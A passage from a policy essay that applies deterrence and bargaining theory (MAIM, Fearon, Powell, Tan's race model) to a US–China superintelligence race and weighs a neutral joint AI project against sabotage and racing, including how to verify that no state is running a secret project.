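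The proposal is also circular. A government is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten to sabotage a rival for crossing a line if it would need inspections to know the line had been crossed. Similarly, Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

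Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They write that in most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They argue that deterrence doesn't depend on inspections, because security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable government to see inside without them. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

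The reply about time is reasonable if the projections are right. The comparison with infrastructure is less convincing, because everyone can see when a power grid fails. A government can deter a visible event even if it is vague about how it would respond. It is much harder to deter something that might be happening inside a data centre without outsiders knowing.

MAIM also requires AI companies to have security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity in its list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, though companies have reason to want strong security to protect their trade secrets.

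### Would sabotage work?

Nuclear retaliation is very likely to cause the damage it threatens, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage is as reliable. The owner can rebuild a data centre, move the work elsewhere, spread it across many sites or hide it. Abecassis adds that developers can restore the last good copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

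Slowing a project down might be enough, though. If the leader is four to nine months ahead, a six-month delay removes most or all of its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues also count stealing model weights as covert sabotage, and a trailing state that copies the leader's model can prevent dominance without damaging the leader's project. But delay helps the trailing state only if it sets the leader back more than it is set back itself. When both projects lose six months, as in those exercises, the gap stays the same.

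Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, that the threat of sabotage gives a state no reason to stop its own programme voluntarily, because it loses the programme either way. In the example, suppose that holding back and having a bid stopped both lead to a stalemate worth 20 to the leader. If rivals stop half of all bids, a leader with a 90% chance of winning if not stopped still values a bid at 55. It would hold back only if a stopped bid left it below −50, which is much worse than losing the race. Sabotage alone can't make the outcome that bad, so rivals would also have to threaten some other punishment. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion and warns that punishment carries a much higher risk of escalation.

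Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't be deterred. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it continued despite repeated warnings, other governments would know how determined it was. That is plausible, but slowing a determined rival doesn't answer the critics' question of whether it would stop.

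A neutral project answers the RAND objection better than MAIM's defenders do. The objection holds only if a state loses as much by halting its programme as by being sabotaged. When a project is on offer, a state that halts gets a share of the results, worth 60 in the example, while a state whose bid fails gets only 20. The leader, which preferred a bid worth 55 to restraint worth 20, therefore prefers the project to both.

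### Would a government dare?

Even a government that could disable a rival's project might be too afraid to do it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders thinking about sabotage would have to consider that, and might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. Washington could make the choice harder by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. (This is the same American policy that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague threats can work. If it does work, it protects the AI project as well as the power grid.)

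Wildeford and Delaney also point out that people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that stopping it is self-defence. They add that norms can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that any race to superintelligence would carry the risk of attacks based on bad intelligence, with or without MAIM. The taboo on hitting data centres, at least, has already weakened. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in open conflict with the United States, so the bombing is weak evidence about whether a government would start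 a war over an AI project.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. If so, the leader might use the power to stop a rival more than the trailing state would, whereas the case for a neutral project depends on the opposite. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme of opinion on preventive conflict and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. The disagreement is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would usually make physical attacks unnecessary.

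Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as their weapons here. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discusses a later version of the Burdette and Demelash study and sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since war becomes more likely if leaders are convinced that AI will be enormously powerful. Those leaders are also the ones who would act to check a rival, so an adviser who explains the stakes makes the check more credible but also makes war more likely.

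In December 2025 Delaney broke the argument into three premises and estimated the probability of each. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down if that happens. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The first estimate depends heavily on nuclear weapons. A commentary from LawAI argues that the winner of the race won't rule the world unless AGI disrupts nuclear deterrence, and a Chinese government that trusted its nuclear deterrent would have less reason to sabotage American AI.

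These are one researcher's guesses, and a regime that slows AI development isn't the same as a stopped bid. But if the chance that a bid fails is roughly 25%, the top row of the table applies. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would join the project only if stalemate were worth less than −30, which is worse than losing outright. A leader with a 65% chance would join if stalemate were worth less than 45. Unreliable checking can still affect a close contest, but it would have little effect on a confident leader.

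### Why a greater danger may not restrain anyone

Under mutual assured destruction, the destructiveness of nuclear war gave states a reason to be cautious. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger of AI gives them no such reason once a race is under way.

In the simplest version of the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the state that deploys first gets a prize worth *V* and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The payoffs are therefore

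- for deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not a state deploys, so the state deploys if *V* is above *I*/*π*, whatever the size of *D*. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a state inside it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

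Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 80% and *D* is 100. A state deploys if the prize is worth more than 12.5, even though deploying has a positive payoff only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. If the prize is worth 20, the state deploys because its payoff is −14, compared with −20 for waiting.

For a nuclear first strike, *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond. A state that waits gets 0, because fear of retaliation also keeps the enemy from attacking. The catastrophe appears only in the payoff for striking, so it doesn't cancel when the two payoffs are compared. The table uses the same numbers for both cases.

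| Prize needed before a state acts | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying AGI in a race | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Nuclear first strike | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The difference comes entirely from the assumption that an AI race has no second strike. In Tan's model, a state that loses the race can't retaliate, so it can't deter the winner. Its rival deploys anyway, and the state that waited suffers any catastrophe along with everyone else. Greater danger widens the suicide region by making more deployments foolish, but it doesn't make the states in this basic model more eager to race.

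Danger speeds up the race when each state thinks it is the more careful one. If a state believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%, then with *D* at 100 it gains 10 in expected safety by going first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It offsets the whole downside of deployment, so the state will deploy however small the prize.

MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing second strike, or a substitute for it. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that, unlike MAD, it works by pre-emption. A state acts before an attack, so it doesn't need to keep weapons in reserve or prove who attacked. They conclude that several of Wildeford and Delaney's comparisons with MAD are misplaced.

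A small extension of Tan's model shows how much the power to stop a rival might achieve. Suppose each state can stop half of the other's deployments after the other has paid for them. Deploying and waiting are now both half as dangerous, so the size of the catastrophe still doesn't affect the choice between them. But a state pays the full cost for half the chance of a prize, so the threshold for deploying doubles from 12.5 to 25. If each can stop nine in ten deployments, it rises to 125. Stopping only some deployments thus makes racing a worse investment without making either state more afraid of a catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe matters only if each state can stop deployments so reliably that its rival doesn't try, because only then is waiting safe.

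This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a shared catastrophe gave the leader a strong reason to join the project, because the two describe different choices. A state can't make its rival more careful just by waiting, but a neutral project binds both states, which is how the risk could fall from 15% to 3%. Tan also contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which covers the time before a race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so if the United States and China can still influence each other's decision to race, Tan's result is too pessimistic.

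The model also supports sharing the prize, a central feature of a neutral project. Tan calculates how large the loser's share must be to keep either state from deploying before it is worthwhile for the two of them together. In the example, that share is 40% when the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, and about 49% when it is set at 1,000. An equal split removes the incentive to go first. Monitoring alone is less dependable because, although it calms both states while neither is close to AGI, a trailing state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

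### How bad would stalemate be?

If rivals can stop each other, the case for a neutral project depends on how good the resulting stalemate would be. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be fairly good. They expect it to postpone superintelligence, prevent many accidents caused by haste and stop anyone from gaining a monopoly, all without a long treaty negotiation. Ordinary AI services would continue. They mention a "CERN for AI" only briefly, as a less-cited version of the monopoly strategy that has attracted less interest from policymakers. Someone who shares their view of stalemate has little need for a neutral project, because stalemate would already provide most of the safety such a project offers.

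Barnett and Scher are less optimistic, rating a world of mutual sabotage threats as carrying a high risk of war and a middling risk of losing control of AI. They think it would be stable only while governments could easily see and disrupt each other's projects. Governments can probably do both now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. If developers learn to do the same training with fewer chips, or in places that are harder to find, the threat of sabotage will weaken and the stalemate may turn back into a race.

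The risk of war can explain the difference between the two stalemates in the running example. Suppose a peaceful stalemate is worth 60, as much as the project, and a war is worth −100. If stalemate carries a one-in-four chance of war, it is worth 20, and the leader with a 90% chance of winning joins the project. If the chance of war is about 6%, stalemate is worth roughly 50 and the same leader races. So the argument for joining gets stronger as stalemate gets more dangerous. But the same danger makes a government more reluctant to begin the sabotage, which reduces the share of bids it would stop. If the danger is great enough to make the project attractive, people may not expect a rival to use sabotage.

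Other RAND authors have looked for ways to avoid relying on such threats. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want governments to use the time to develop inspections and even joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together. Hendrycks and Khoja describe these tools as the basis for enforceable agreements, since a wary government is unlikely to accept a halt unless it can detect and stop a violation.

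A neutral project would need the same protection. In the version of the example where losing is worth −100, a one-in-ten chance that the rival would use the project as cover and win anyway lowered the project's value from 60 to 44. If members could stop half of those attempts and keep the project running, its value would rise to 52. The power to stop a rival can therefore make joining safer even for a leader that doesn't especially fear stalemate.

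## Why rivals who would both gain may still not agree

Two governments can both expect to lose from a race and still fail to agree on an alternative. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in wars. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that fighting always destroys something of value. If two states could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the losses. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides didn't settle, as well as what each hoped to gain.

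### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1, which they can divide however they like. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If *x* is A's share under a peaceful deal, both prefer the deal to war whenever

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, and its width is their combined cost of fighting. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

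An AI race fits the same model. In the earlier basic example, a leader with a 70% chance of winning refuses an equal share of the project's 120, because that share is worth 60 and racing is worth 70 to it. Other terms would make both states better off. If the leader got 80 and the trailing state got 40, each would get more than it would from racing, which is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the trailing state.

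Fearon gives three reasons why rational states might fail to agree on a deal that would benefit them both. They may have private information and a reason to lie about it, they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal, or what they are competing for may be impossible to divide.

### Secrets and overconfidence

If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. In general, if A puts its chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, the bargaining range disappears when *p* + *r* − 1 is greater than *a* + *b*, the total cost of fighting. States can therefore be overconfident up to that total and still have a deal both would accept.

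In the earlier case, where Washington gave itself a 65% chance and Beijing gave itself 62%, they demanded a total of 127 from a project worth only 120, so no division could have satisfied both. Including the risk of a shared catastrophe makes agreement much easier. If that risk is 15% in the race and 3% in the project, racing is worth about 40 to Washington and 38 to Beijing, while the project is worth 110 in total. Agreement is then possible as long as their estimated chances add up to no more than about 165%. This only helps if both governments believe the risk estimates.

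Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same evidence would agree on each side's odds of winning a war, so if they rationally disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. They couldn't simply tell the Russians, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

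AI developers have similar secrets, including unreleased models and methods that a rival could copy. A leader also has reason to exaggerate its lead when the two sides are dividing the project, and to understate it when its rival is considering sabotage. A trailing state has reason to understate the gap to get a larger share. Fearon shows that in a simple bargaining model, statements alone change nothing, because every type of government would make whichever statement got it the best offer. A convincing signal has to be one that a weaker state would be unable or unwilling to send. Releasing a powerful model would be convincing, but the rival could learn from it.

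Even a sensible negotiator may then gamble on a low offer. Suppose Beijing's chance of winning the race is either 30% or 50%. Beijing knows which, but Washington only thinks there is a 70% chance that the lower figure is right. Beijing would accept an offer of just over 50 out of 120 in either case, leaving Washington with about 70. An offer of just over 30 would leave Washington with about 90 if Beijing accepted. If Beijing's chance of winning is 50%, though, it would refuse, and Washington would face an even race worth 50 to it. The low offer is worth about 78 to Washington on average, so Washington makes it and accepts a 30% chance of a race that both sides could have avoided.

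Secrets may not be the main cause of disagreement in practice. A rational government that lacks information should take a rival's firmness as a sign that its own chances of winning a war are lower, but Fearon knew of no clear case of a government doing so. Analysts may just find it too hard to predict who would win. That seems at least as likely with AI, where the tests are poor. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

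Better information doesn't always bring agreement either. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses Britain in the 1930s as an example. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions while they found out. By 1939 they were much surer, and they preferred to fight. If the American or Chinese government learned a lot about the other's intentions, it might also decide that it preferred to fight.

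### A prize that only one state can hold

Dominance seems indivisible, because two states can't both dominate each other. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but doubts that it often does, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

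Powell thinks indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war. If A had a 60% chance of winning the prize in a war, a lottery with the same odds would spare both sides the damage. But this works only if the loser accepts the result. Powell compares it with arbitration, which saves the parties to a contract dispute the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. A lottery for world dominance would be worthless because the losing government would have a strong reason to resume its AI programme immediately.

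The technology itself is easy to divide. The difficulty is getting both states to keep sharing it.

### When power is about to shift

Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power often underlies wars over rising rivals, surprise attacks and strategic territory. A state that is about to become stronger wants to avoid an attack now, so it promises its rival a good share for years to come. Once it is stronger, it has no reason to keep that promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes how both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would be worthless.

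The numbers below are illustrative and use Fearon's version of the model, which Powell builds on. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The whole future counts nine times as much as the present, so the prize is worth 10 in total. The trailing state has a 50% chance of winning a war today and a 5% chance once the leader has pulled ahead. In a war, it would suffer losses worth 10% of the prize per period, and the winner would keep the prize for good.

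| What the trailing state does | This period | All later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights now | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Accepts peace while the leader pulls ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts peace with shared technology | up to 1 | 3.6 | up to 4.6 |

In the first row, the trailing state gets half the prize on average, minus the 10% lost by fighting. In the second, the leader hands over the most it can, which is this period's entire prize. Afterwards, the trailing state would win only 5% on average by fighting and would still lose 10%, so the leader has no reason to give it anything. The trailing state therefore attacks, even though both sides know that the war will be wasteful. In the third row, shared technology keeps the trailing state's strength at 50%. Its threat to fight remains worth 40% of the prize in every later period, so the leader has to keep offering at least that much.

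Powell's own formula treats costs and offers somewhat differently and is kinder to the trailing state, but the choice is the same. Fighting is worth 4.5 and peace at most 2.3 if the leader pulls ahead, or 5.95 if strength stays equal. Powell also gives a general condition for failure. Let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide, *M* what the leader could secure by fighting now, *M′* what it could secure by fighting next period, and *m* what the trailing state could secure now. Each period counts *δ* times as much as the one before, which here is 0.9. Bargaining breaks down when

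*δM′* − *M* > *B* − (*M* + *m*)

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. With Powell's costs and the numbers above, the shift is about 3.2 and the saving is 1.

A neutral project helps mainly by preventing that shift in power. The trailing state doesn't have to believe its rival's promise about how it will use a lead, because the rival doesn't get a lead. Fearon noted that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something similar, called "compensation", letting rivals make matching gains when one of them acquired territory. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that if both superpowers have the AI systems, the existing balance of power survives.

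In the example, the trailing state prefers peace as long as its later strength stays above about 43%, so it could accept a project that tilted slightly towards the leader.

But the same calculation weakens the case for a project if AI changes the military balance less than many people fear. If the trailing state's strength would fall only to 45%, peace is worth up to 4.15 without a project, and that state has no reason to attack. If countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, as Fearon expects, a drop to 5% is implausible.

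The trailing state could have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Chinese leaders might fear years of American demands over trade or Taiwan, backed by a military they could no longer match.

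*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, also treats the commitment problem as the more serious of the two main dangers. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could let countries make binding commitments, which might eventually help solve the problem. But that help might arrive only after the shift in power that made it necessary.

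### The advantage of cheating first

An agreement can also fail without any long-term decline, if whoever breaks it first gains a large advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can deter a shopkeeper from cheating a customer, who might take their business elsewhere for years, but it doesn't deter the gunslingers, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

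Let *f* be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and *s* be A's chance if B does. Let *a* and *b* be A's and B's losses from fighting, as shares of the prize. A stable deal has to give A more than *f* − *a*, or A would strike, and less than *s* + *b*, or B would. If *f* is 70% and *s* is 30%, no stable deal exists unless the two sides' losses total more than 40% of the prize. Both sides would still prefer many divisions to war, but neither can rely on the other to respect one.

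Rivals may not trust each other's promises to pause AI development if a short period of secret work could give one of them a decisive lead. A neutral project should reduce the advantage of cheating, since a state that left would start from roughly the same technology as the state that stayed. Some advantage would remain, because a member could add its own secret work to what it had learned in the project.

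Fearon is less worried about the trust dilemma because two states should be able to solve it by talking. If he is right, Katzke and Futerman's description of the AI race is rather hopeful. However, a government that secretly preferred to win would give the same speeches about restraint, so its rival still has to work out whether it means them.

### Attacking on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study what happens when the trailing state can't be sure whether the leader is about to pull ahead. They note that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a state's choice to invest in its military, rather than from economic growth, which is largely outside its control. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may try to finish a weapon before they find out, and rivals who expect this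 may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, says the model's key innovation is the delay between investing and gaining military strength. The delay gives a rival time to attack. The case under discussion was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

In the running illustration, a small suspicion might be enough to start a war. Suppose an honest peace gives the trailing state half of the prize for good, which is worth 5. If the leader is secretly pulling ahead, peace gives the trailing state half of this period's prize and then nothing, which is worth 0.5. Fighting now is worth 4. The trailing state attacks if it sees more than about a 22% chance of a secret project, so it may well attack a leader that is probably keeping its word. If it would lose half as much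 from war, fighting is worth 4.5 and a suspicion of about 11% is enough.

When sabotage is easier to carry out, a government can threaten it more easily, but will also use it on weaker evidence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, as supporters of MAIM do, that easy sabotage will keep the peace.

In *Known Unknowns*, perfect transparency keeps the peace even without a neutral project, but a government that gave up threatening investments in AI would also give up the civilian benefits, as with disarmament. A neutral project that shared its results would let both countries go on investing, provided neither built something better in secret.

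### When the rival gains more

A leader might trust its rival to keep a deal and still refuse it because the deal would help the rival more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this argument against the liberal theory that international institutions can help states cooperate. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco expects a state to stay out of an arrangement if it believes its partners will gain relatively more, even when its own gains would be large. A state's security depends on its strength compared with others, so it tries to stop them from improving their position.

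Suppose a state values a project at its own gain minus some fraction *k* of the amount by which its rival gains more. If the project would make the leader better off by 10 and the trailing state by 50, the leader values it at 10 − 40*k* and refuses it if *k* is above one quarter.

Duncan Snidal accepts that such concerns hinder cooperation between two states, but argues that they matter much less when there are more. A country with many rivals may fall behind the others if it turns down a good deal with one of them. This gives little reassurance about a project between the United States and China, since no third country is close to either in AI. Snidal also thinks relative gains do much less harm when the states aren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. That is more encouraging, but only up to a point. In the trust dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each side,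 and acting alone gave 3 to the one who acted and 1 to the other. If *k* is above one half, acting alone becomes the better choice, and the trust dilemma turns into a prisoner's dilemma.

In Powell's model, even a state that doesn't care about its rank will worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could later use it to win a war. If war is too damaging to be a serious option, unequal gains are harmless and cooperation becomes possible again. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the question in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative gains hinder cooperation less as the number of states grows.

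For AI, Powell's version seems the most useful because it focuses on what each side could do with its gains. A cancer drug that saves twice as many lives in China as in the United States doesn't affect American security, but a model that finds flaws in military software could, and the same project might produce both. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes a related point about the border dispute between India and China. When two states divide a fixed good, one can get more only if the other gets less, even if the deal creates goodwill. Computing power is fixed in this way at any given moment, but scientific knowledge isn't.

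The two governments may also measure their gains from different starting points. Goldstein and Salib compare the project with today's balance of power, which it would preserve. An American official might instead compare it with a future in which the United States wins the AI race, and see the project as a large concession to Beijing.

### What the leader must be offered, and when

The leader would benefit from avoiding a preventive attack, but perhaps not enough to justify sharing the technology. In the power-shift illustration, a war leaves the leader with 4 if it loses as much from the fighting as its rival does. If the technology is shared, the leader can keep almost 6, because the trailing state will settle for slightly more than 4 out of 10. If the leader pulls ahead and nobody attacks, it gets all 10. Sharing is the better choice only if the chance of an attack is above two thirds.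 Burdette and Demelash consider such attacks unlikely, so on these numbers the leader would need another reason to join.

Powell notes that models of war usually leave out the cost of staying armed, and that a state may prefer a war to paying for deterrence forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A project that ended the contest would spare both sides such costs. The saving is probably smaller for AI, though, because much of the spending also produces things people want to buy.

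The most direct way to persuade a state to join is to offer it a larger share of the project. The table shows which shares both states would accept in the basic example. The last column adds the shared catastrophe, with the same risks as before.

| Leader's chance of winning a race | Leader's acceptable share, basic example | Leader's acceptable share with shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% to 58% | 26% to 74% |
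| 60% | 50% to 67% | 34% to 81% |
| 75% | 63% to 79% | 44% to 92% |
| 90% | 75% to 92% | 55% to 100% |

In the basic example, some division is always acceptable to both sides, but the smallest share the leader will accept rises with its confidence. A leader with a 90% chance wants at least three quarters. If that meant three quarters of the computing power, the project would create the imbalance it was supposed to prevent. The trailing state in the power-shift illustration would fight rather than let its strength fall below 43%. The joint lab that Goldstein and Salib propose would split the computing power for running models roughly equally, which leaves little room to reward the leader with extra computing power.

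Side payments could make up the difference, as long as they don't add much to military power. China might offer money, access to its markets or a larger American share of the royalties on new medicines. Such payments are compatible with equal access to the models. They would also partly address Grieco's objection, because the leader's gain would no longer be so much smaller than its rival's.

The leader would then face a commitment problem of its own. It couldn't take back a model once China had a copy, but China could stop paying at any time. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

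Dividing the exchange into small steps may help. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, they never fight. A large, sudden shift can cause war. When war destroys a tenth of the prize, Powell finds that one side's chance of victory must jump by about 11 percentage points to make war certain. Handing over a finished superintelligence might well cause a bigger jump than that, but sharing research as it happens, with payments along the way, probably wouldn't.

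A deal that is good for both countries may still be bad for the people who have to sign it. Powell models a government that is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins than if it settles. Suppose its country has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. Whichever faction is in office takes 80% of what the country gets, and the opposition takes the rest. If the governing faction has a 50% chance of staying in office after a settlement and an 80% chance after a victory, it can expect 27.5% of the prize from the best settlement the other country would accept, and 30.6% from war. Officials or companies that expect to run the winning AI system could have the same reason to prefer a race, and no payment to their country as a whole would change their minds.

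This suggests that agreement is easier before anyone knows who will win. When the odds are even, an equal split suits both sides and nobody has to negotiate over payments. As one side's prospects improve, it wants more, and the trailing state has less it can offer without weakening itself further. The United States already had the bomb when it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused.

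But governments also have reasons to wait. Early on, they may not believe AI will be powerful enough to justify such an unusual institution. They may also haggle longer because the terms could last decades, and each may hope next year's models will improve its bargaining position. Waiting could even help if it produced convincing evidence that a race was dangerous, because the leader would then accept a smaller share.

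If the earlier rough estimate of its odds is right, an American government that dismisses the danger may already want more than half. One that takes the danger seriously could still accept equal shares, but might not if its lead grew by a few months.

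## How each side can check for a secret project

A neutral project is safe to join only if no member is secretly building a better AI. A government would want evidence that none is before it gave up its own projects.

### How long a cheat needs

*Breakout time* is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to turn a secret effort into a decisive advantage. (The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb.) The other side has to find the effort early enough to respond. If breakout takes *B* months, a response takes *R* months, and the other side detects cheating at a constant rate of *d* a month, the chance that a cheat escapes is

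*e*^(−*d*(*B* − *R*))

Suppose *d* is 0.2, which means about an 18% chance of detection each month, and a response takes three months. If breakout takes 12 months, the other side has nine months to notice, and the cheat escapes about 17% of the time. If AI speeds up AI research enough to shorten breakout to six months, the other side has three months to notice, and the cheat escapes about 55% of the time.

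That change could lead an honest member to cheat. In the running example, the project is worth 60 to a state and winning is worth 100. Suppose a state that gets caught ends up in a stalemate worth 20. Cheating then has a higher expected value than staying in the project if the state's chance of avoiding detection is above 50%, so a government that kept the agreement when breakout took 12 months would break it when breakout took six.

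| Breakout time | Chance of escape if *d* is 0.2 | Detection rate needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17% | 0.08 a month |
| 9 months | 30% | 0.12 a month |
| 6 months | 55% | 0.23 a month |
| 4 months | 82% | 0.69 a month |

If the stalemate is worth 50 instead of 20, a state loses less by getting caught, so the rates in the last column have to be more than twice as high.

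A constant detection rate is a simplification, since a secret project probably leaves more traces as it grows. I know of no good estimate of the rate for AI, and the breakout time is uncertain too.

### What else the inspectors would see

A state could prove that it isn't cheating on an arms agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would also learn things that would be useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore think fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation for why states rarely make such agreements.

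In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by breaking the deal and attacking. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements. Suppose any inspections that gave a detection rate above 0.4 would also expose a country's defences. On the figures in the table, the two states could then make a deal if breakout takes six months, but not if it takes four.

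In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however quickly one of them could arm. Monitoring could then be perfect, so the other state would learn of any cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal. I doubt this holds for a neutral project. A leader that joins one hands over its technology, so a rival that later cheats starts from a better position than it would have without the project.

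Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

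Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain didn't want inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

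The superpowers did better in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The eventual treaty allowed much narrower inspections. For example, a sensor at a missile factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Such political shifts can be quite sudden. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible.

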